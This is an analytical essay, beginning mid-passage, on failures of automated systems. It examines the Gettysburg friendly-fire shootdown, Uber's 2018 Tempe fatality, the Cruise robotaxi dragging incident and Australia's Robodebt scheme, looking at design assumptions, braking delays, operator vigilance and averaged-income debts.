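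An operator who wrongly believes the equipment is working will treat silence as strong evidence when it is worthless. A console encourages this mistake if it shows an unanswered query and a failed receiver in the same way. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar mistake with the radio when they took a pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, though he was probably not listening.

### Two missiles in about a minute

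The first F/A-18 had been refuelling other jets and was on its approach to the carrier. Its two crew members watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit and were rescued with minor injuries.

About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot used the afterburners to try to outrun the missile, and the crew prepared to eject. They saw its motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

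Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At about the same time, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile now carried the symbol for a friendly aircraft. As with the Sides, people outside the firing ship had information that its captain needed. But Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

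### Training, the captain or the software

The Navy released the investigation in December 2025 with many conclusions and all disciplinary measures blacked out. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. It mentions no equipment fault.

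The investigators blamed the captain more directly. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", along with the view that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also listed the faults in IFF and Link 16, but concluded that the captain could have understood and mitigated them.

One official who briefed reporters told TWZ that the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, yet it describes malfunctions in the IFF and the E-2D's radar. That statement may mean only that no hardware broke, since officials spoke mainly of software.

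These accounts are compatible. The software fault was widespread and more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so the fault presumably led to a shootdown only when other conditions were present. A crew that had trained with the carrier's pilots and knew the return plan might have recognised the jets without IFF. The ship's crew had seen the IFF fail for weeks, which supports the criticism of the captain and of those who did not pass on the reports.

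The public summary is still misleading because it omits the fault that made the jets look unknown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, was more candid, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the state of the equipment and the strike group's lack of proficiency.

### Misread data and missing data

Anyone on the Vincennes who doubted that the aircraft was descending could have checked its altitude on a console. Rechecking the display on the Gettysburg would have made the mistake more convincing, because the IFF reply would still have been missing. An operator there needed information from outside the display, such as a list of current faults, the flight plan or a call to the carrier.

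The two errors therefore call for different design changes. Fogarty and Crowe wanted correct information to be easier to see, and showing the aircraft's altitude on the large screen would have contradicted the reports of a dive. The Gettysburg's crew needed to see the condition of the system itself, including when it had last received a valid IFF reply from any aircraft. The Vincennes had a smaller version of the same problem, since its IFF indicator displayed a reply without making it obvious that it came from the airport.

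After the 2024 shootdown, the Navy introduced software repairs and 15 training initiatives. Training can teach a crew to ask whether IFF is working, but during a missile attack they would find out sooner from a console that flagged outdated replies and a failed receiver.

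## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car had collected the measurements it needed, but its software discarded some of them.

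The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Uber intended the system to drive by itself on mapped routes, roughly Level 4 on the automation scale, but during testing the car was under supervisory control. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez on the night of the crash, sat at the wheel and had to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or computer failure during the trip.

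### Five seconds of changing labels

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its assessment algorithm worked in four steps:

1. It opened a track for each object and assigned it a type: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".
2. It gave most types a likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.
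3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go.
4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or direction.

Herzberg's type changed repeatedly as she crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Assigned type | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
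| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Can no longer steer around her; one-second delay begins |
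| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### How each new label erased her movement

Whenever the system changed an object's type, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. That left it with a single position, which is not enough to calculate speed or direction. If the new type lasted long enough, the system could start to build a new history, but it stopped using that too when the type changed again.

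A straight line through the lost positions could have predicted the collision more than two seconds before the system first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane, which it did 1.5 seconds before the impact. She was about 10 feet from the central reservation when the radar detected her. After another 1.7 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which, given the width of the road, means she had walked roughly 10 more feet. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the impact.

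Besides losing the history, the system made wrong assumptions about where she was going. It classified her as a bicycle for about a second but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to bicycles. Even the correct type might not have helped much. The system gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The designers had in effect assumed that types would be stable and that people would cross at crosswalks. The result was a functional insufficiency whose triggering condition was a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

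Uber knew that people jaywalked. It used motorised dummies to train safety drivers for this, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, PBL argued that any proper hazard identification would have exposed the gap.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its type changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber found that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they wrote this version, so the result shows that they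 fixed this failure but doesn't show that they found others like it.

### One second without braking

Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. When it detected one, it held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over.

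But the system gave the driver no signal when the one-second delay began, and she was supposed to notice the hazard herself. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if hard braking would have made the collision less severe.

A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed on reaching that point would have been:

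√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

Uber's second limit ruled this out because it made braking build up gradually, taking more than a second to reach 7 m/s². Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. The police measured the Volvo's maximum braking on that road at about 9 m/s². At that rate, ignoring the brakes' response time, the car would have stopped in 21 metres, just short of her. By the time the system recognised the emergency, its limits on braking therefore mattered more than the delay.

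### The factory braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

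Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get past, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

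According to PBL, Uber should have changed its radar frequencies instead of switching off Volvo's system. Uber made that change after the crash and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Both systems were running together when testing resumed nine months later, so the technical obstacles, though real, could be solved.

### From two operators to one

With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied heavily on the person at the wheel. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people. One watched the road, while the other recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave the recording task to the driver, who used a tablet on the dashboard. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, still used two people.

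Uber told investigators that putting one person in each car instead of two let it run more cars, and that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. But the second person had also helped watch the road and could see if the driver picked up a phone. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) quotes Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, saying that his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. Two drivers whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told the magazine that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them.

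Uber had evidence that its drivers did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, even though supervisors seldom checked the recordings from the in-car cameras. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed hers. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second person back in each car.

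### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. Her personal phone was streaming a television talent show throughout the trip.

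What she was looking at remains disputed. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but according to its records she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. The camera had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before the trip, but it did not show what was on the screen.

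On either account, Vasquez was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. The police calculated that if Vasquez had been watching, she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

### Driver or company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

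The courts never ruled on Uber's share of the blame. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, avoiding a possible precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the decision "doesn't exonerate Uber" (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

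At that hearing the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green thinks the NTSB was right to stress that a driver inevitably loses vigilance after completing the same route 72 times without trouble, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named Vasquez as the probable cause. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation.

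The last argument is weak here, because an attentive driver would have had several seconds to react. Green's argument is stronger, and the experiments on vigilance support his general point. But a driver's vigilance fades involuntarily, while starting a television show is a choice. Flavio Beltran, one of the drivers fired over a photograph, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct went well beyond his own lapse.

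Although the driver was guilty, Uber's design rested on an unsound assumption. It required drivers to be attentive at every moment, and the company's own disciplinary records showed that some were not. A more conscientious driver would probably have saved Herzberg, but the factory braking system or software that kept track of her previous positions might have too. Uber controlled both, and it also chose to have only one person in the car.

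### False alarms and missed hazards

An automated system that brakes on weak evidence of a hazard will sometimes brake for things that are not there, but waiting for strong evidence makes it react too late to some real hazards. Needless braking is dangerous too, because the car behind may not stop in time. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. These figures do not show how many of the rear-end collisions followed needless braking.

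Suppose a system reports 1,000 emergencies, of which only ten are real (all the figures in this example are invented except the 34%). If it brakes at once, it makes 990 needless hard stops. Suppose that waiting one second clears up 95% of the false alarms, leaving about 50 needless stops. But in four of the ten real emergencies, the lost second means that the car can no longer avoid a collision unless the driver acts. If the driver fails to act with probability *q*, the delay causes 4 × *q* collisions:

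- With a driver who misses one emergency in a hundred, 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 collisions.
- With a driver who looks away 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, and misses whatever happens meanwhile, 4 × 0.34 ≈ 1.4 collisions.

The same delay prevents about 940 needless stops in both cases, but leads to 34 times as many collisions with the second driver. Uber could not judge whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing how attentive its drivers were, and it rarely checked.

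Designers can also make the trade-off less severe. If the car had sounded a warning at the start of the delay, a false alarm would have annoyed the driver instead of causing a hard stop, although drivers would learn to ignore the sound if it came too often. The car could also have slowed gently while it could not identify the object ahead, as it couldn't for much of the last five seconds. Better predictions reduce both kinds of mistake. When Uber resumed testing, it had removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and it told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, where stopping takes about a third of the distance it takes at 45 mph, so the system had more time to confirm a hazard before it had to brake.

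## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

Uber's test car had a driver who could have braked, but by 2023 Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco in cars without drivers. At 9:29 pm on 2 October, one of these cars, empty at the time, hit a woman whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path. It stopped briefly, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

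Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis before releasing it. Smith writes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports and drew much harsher conclusions from the same evidence.

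### A collision in the next lane

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

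| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software drops her track | About 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
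| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop the car | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The software tracked the woman for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It predicted where she and the Nissan would go, and checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. It did not check whether they would hit each other, and Koopman infers that it had no way to represent such a collision. The design in effect assumed that road users who were not heading for the car's lane would stay out of it.

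The woman was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds. During that time the Cruise software lost track of her, and afterwards it detected her only intermittently. It braked in response to an unidentified object in the space ahead, but the Cruise car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a crash, a part of the software called the collision detection subsystem chose what the car should do. Cruise removed the thresholds from the published analysis, but the main steps are clear:

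1. Sensors register a contact.
2. The subsystem looks up the objects that the car was tracking just before the contact, and works out whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right.
3. It sorts the object into one of two groups. Anything that is not a motor vehicle or similarly large counts as a vulnerable person.
4. It estimates the severity and chooses between stopping where it is and pulling over.

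The error occurred in step 2, when the subsystem placed the woman beside the car and recorded a side impact. She was lying face down in front of the bumper. The car's body blocks its lidar's view of the area immediately around it, so the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The subsystem had no consistent track of her to correct the error. The left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after the bumper hit her.

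The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision with a person, but for a side collision the subsystem chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road.

The failure to recognise her as a pedestrian did not matter at this stage, because step 3 treats every unidentified object as a person. Cruise's designers had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where. If the subsystem had treated the impact as possibly frontal when the position was uncertain, the car would have stayed where it was.

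A correct map might also have kept the car in place. The car did not need to pull over because it was already in the outermost lane, next to a cycle lane. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. Exponent counts the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that a car has to remain safe when its map is wrong.

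Once the car was moving, a camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. Her body also held back the wheels, which began to turn at different speeds. According to Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software diagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. It was programmed to stop the car for that fault. Without this second wrong diagnosis, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

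### When moving out of traffic is the greater risk

When an automated car cannot or should not continue, it seeks a stable stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's software usually tried to reach this state away from moving traffic.

There are good reasons to pull over, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit by another driver or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis obstructing roads and disrupting their work. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately in response to this criticism, though the published reports don't confirm it.

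The design assumption was that moving out of traffic is safer than staying put. That is reasonable after a scrape with another car, but not when somebody may be underneath. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a person is trapped, *D* is the harm from dragging that person, and *W* is the expected harm from blocking the lane while someone checks. Moving at once is safer only if:

*p* × *D* < *W*

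On a street with a 25 mph limit, *W* is small for a check lasting several seconds, but *D* may be a death, so *p* has to be tiny to justify moving. The software chose the pullover less than two seconds after the car hit something it was programmed to treat as a person, in effect setting *p* to zero.

### Remote staff who connected too late

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona answered requests from its cars but did not drive them or watch them continuously. After the crash, the car sent a request for help and then moved off without waiting for a reply. It had been stationary for about 0.05 seconds, too short for anyone to intervene.

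Koopman calculates that the remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote in a message quoted by Luu that the car had moved one or two lengths before they connected. One of the staff later described seeing the woman thrown onto the car's bonnet and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise had laid off a quarter of its staff, and neither gave an interview.

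In every account, the dragging began before any remote staff had connected to the car. Uber's software had delayed braking for a second, partly to give its driver time to act. Cruise's software moved the stopped car without waiting for remote staff, although waiting would only have kept it stationary.

### Whether the car could have avoided her

Cruise wrote in its public statement that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case". When officials asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision, a Cruise lawyer privately called the question an "insane hypothetical", according to Luu.

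Exponent's own figures do not support the word "unavoidably". It calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if the software had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, allowing for the time the brakes take to respond. The software gave the order 0.53 seconds after that point, by which time the car had covered about 4.4 of the 6.55 metres between them. She had only just landed in the lane at the 0.78-second mark, so stopping in time would have required an instant reaction. Koopman accepts that some delay may be necessary, partly to limit false alarms, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries. Exponent did not calculate by how much.

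The car would have had much more time if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That happened 2.9 seconds before the second impact, which left 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent nevertheless states in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Under these assumptions, a collision was less certain than the conclusion suggests. The car travelled roughly 23 metres between the two impacts. A driver who held a steady 17.6 mph and reacted in two seconds would have needed about 20 metres to stop, while one who took three seconds would have hit her before braking.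 Exponent points out that some drivers would not have noticed the first collision because of glare or the car's windscreen pillar.

Koopman also criticises the car's earlier driving. While the woman was in its lane, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react when she was thrown back into its lane. Koopman considers it foreseeable that a vehicle will hit someone and throw them into the next lane.

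He is right that the car had a realistic chance to avoid her, since it had recorded the Nissan hitting her and a computer does not need two seconds to react. That does not make Cruise responsible for the first collision. The police held the Nissan's driver most at fault, and Smith warns that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" is an unfairly incomplete summary.

The two sides agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. It also reported no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as evidence of functional insufficiencies, a description that fits both the blind area near the bumper and the system's lack of a concept of a collision between other road users. The lane edge is different because someone had labelled it incorrectly on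 the map, so "no software fault" is true only if the map does not count as software.

### Three more weeks on the road

Information about the dragging was slow to reach the people who could act on it. Contractors at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed the car had moved after hitting the woman, but Cruise's incident team at first rated the crash as minor. The car's full video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28. At 3:45, before that notification, an engineer told colleagues that the remote-assistance data showed the car had driven on with her underneath.

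Later that day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. The cars therefore kept running with the same collision software.

Regulators could have forced Cruise to act, but the company did not tell them about the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video officials saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and that its staff said nothing about the part officials may have missed. The department learned of the car's second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, partly because the omission had hindered its assessment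 of the cars' safety.

Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country on 26 October. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a week later, covered the collision detection software in all 950 cars. The defect, according to the report, was that a car could pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that with the new software, the car in the 2 October collision would have stayed where it was.

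Cruise had spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often the problem might recur. The result was one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. Testing over that distance could easily have missed the flaw, but a larger fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have had one to ten such collisions annually.

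The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three of the collisions caused injuries. In all five, the car tried and failed to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 without deciding whether the cars should have reacted sooner, because the recall addressed the post-collision defect and Cruise no longer had any automated cars on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

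## Robodebt: averaged income treated as proof of debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency replaced caseworkers in its debt reviews with an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office, and demanded money back when the two didn't match. It asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the federal judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The average was about A$4,070 per person.

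Much of the evidence comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of the commission's July 2023 report. The scheme's assessment algorithm was far simpler than those in the earlier cases, since its main operation was division.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when the person is short of money. Employers gave the tax office only a total for a period, and they could state that period as the whole financial year even if the job had lasted three months. Leaving out some rules for special circumstances, the scheme worked like this:

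1. The system compares the income that employers reported with the income the recipient declared.
2. If they differ, it sends the recipient a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient supplies details that explain the difference, the matter ends there.
4. If the recipient doesn't reply, can't explain the difference or agrees with the employer's figure, the system spreads the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the reported period. This is income averaging.
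5. For each fortnight in which the recipient drew benefit, the system works out how much benefit the averaged income would have allowed. It treats anything above that as an overpayment and adds up the overpayments to get the debt.

Step 4 relies on the assumption that people earned their annual income in equal instalments, one 26th each fortnight, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. But many people on benefits have casual jobs or work for part of the year. The assumption fits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

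### A debt without an overpayment

The financial year 2012–13 was one of the first three that the scheme reviewed. Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, paid a single person without children about $490 a fortnight. The first $62 of fortnightly income made no difference. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar between $62 and $250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. For a fortnightly income *y* above $250, the reduction was therefore:

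0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (*y* − 250) = 94 + 0.6 × (*y* − 250)

Suppose someone has no work from July to December, declares no income and draws the full benefit for 13 fortnights. In January the person finds a job at $1,000 a fortnight, tells the agency and stops drawing benefit. The employer reports $13,000 for the year. Ignoring minor supplements and concessions, the figures are:

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
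|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | $490 | None |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit that averaged income would allow | $246 | $246 |
| Apparent overpayment | $244 | None, because no benefit was paid |

The system calculates a debt of 13 × $244 = $3,172, although every declaration was true and every payment correct. A 10% penalty, which the agency called a "recovery fee", could raise this to about $3,489. If the job had paid $2,000 a fortnight, the averaged income would have been $1,000, too high for any benefit, and the person would have appeared to owe the whole $6,370 received while out of work.

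Averaging moves income from one half of the year to the other without changing the total. On the averaged figures, the person in the first example should also have received $246 a fortnight from January to June, or $3,198, which is slightly more than the supposed debt. But the scheme covered only fortnights in which it had paid benefit, so it charged people for the income that averaging added to those fortnights without crediting them for the income that averaging removed from the others.

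### What recipients had to do to stop a false debt

Like the Uber and Cruise software, the scheme had a functional insufficiency, and its triggering condition, an uneven income, was common among the people it reviewed. The scheme was safe only if recipients noticed and corrected its mistakes. In effect, they were doing the operator's job without training and often without knowing it.

| The recipient had to | What got in the way |
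|---|---|
| Receive the letter | The agency wrote to the postal address or online account on its records, which could be years out of date |
| Understand what was at stake | The letter asked people to confirm or update their income, without warning that the agency would average it |
| Have old payslips | Reviews went back about five years, while the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months |
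| Get missing records from employers | Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want to reveal that they had been on benefits |
| Find the error and contest it | Debt notices did not explain the calculation |

The agency deliberately made some of these steps harder. After taking advice on "behavioural insights", its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, which the savings depended on. Nobody had tested the online screens with users before the full launch in September 2016, and the site sometimes went down.

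Answering honestly could also produce a false debt. The person in the example could log on and confirm the employer's name and the $13,000 figure because both were correct. The system would then average the $13,000 and issue the debt.

If a recipient did not reply, the scheme proceeded as if they had accepted the income figure. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the agency could expect most people not to reply. Their silence proved little, because a letter sent to an old address goes unanswered whether or not the person owes money. The missing IFF replies on the Gettysburg also proved little, but the ship's crew did not know their receiver was faulty, whereas the agency had the pilot results.

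By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. In-house lawyers later appeared to assume that a debt found by averaging also showed that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, which was the ground for the penalty. Under that reasoning, the invented income in the example would be treated as proof of misconduct as well as debt.

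### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Before Robodebt, the agency had for years matched its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. It selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers also averaged income, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result reflected their real earnings.

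The new scheme was meant to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, 52 times the old pace. If the share of reviews that ended in a wrong debt had stayed the same, there would have been 52 times as many wrong debts a year. That share was also likely to rise, because the old reviews had taken the most suspicious files first, so the remaining mismatches were weaker evidence of debt, and the new scheme made fewer checks before acting on them.

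Caseworkers had protected recipients in two ways. They could notice that somebody had worked for only half the year, and their slow pace limited how many people a bad rule could affect before someone questioned it. An automated system without that limit needs a much better rule, but Robodebt's rule was worse than the one caseworkers had used.

Returning staff to the process was not enough to fix it. A 2015 version of the scheme used staff instead of the automated online process, but still raised debts from tax-office figures when recipients did not respond. After the online system failed, the agency brought in large numbers of temporary staff to cope with enquiries, but it kept averaging income. Officers had previously protected recipients because they had the time and the duty to find out what each person had really earned.

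The software also had ordinary programming errors. It sometimes deleted income people had declared and counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. Correcting those errors would not have changed the half-year worker's debt, which came from averaging.

### The case for the scheme

The government that took office in 2013 had promised to control the budget, and Scott Morrison, then social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials could point to hundreds of thousands of unreviewed mismatches. The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from people who had declared their income incorrectly.

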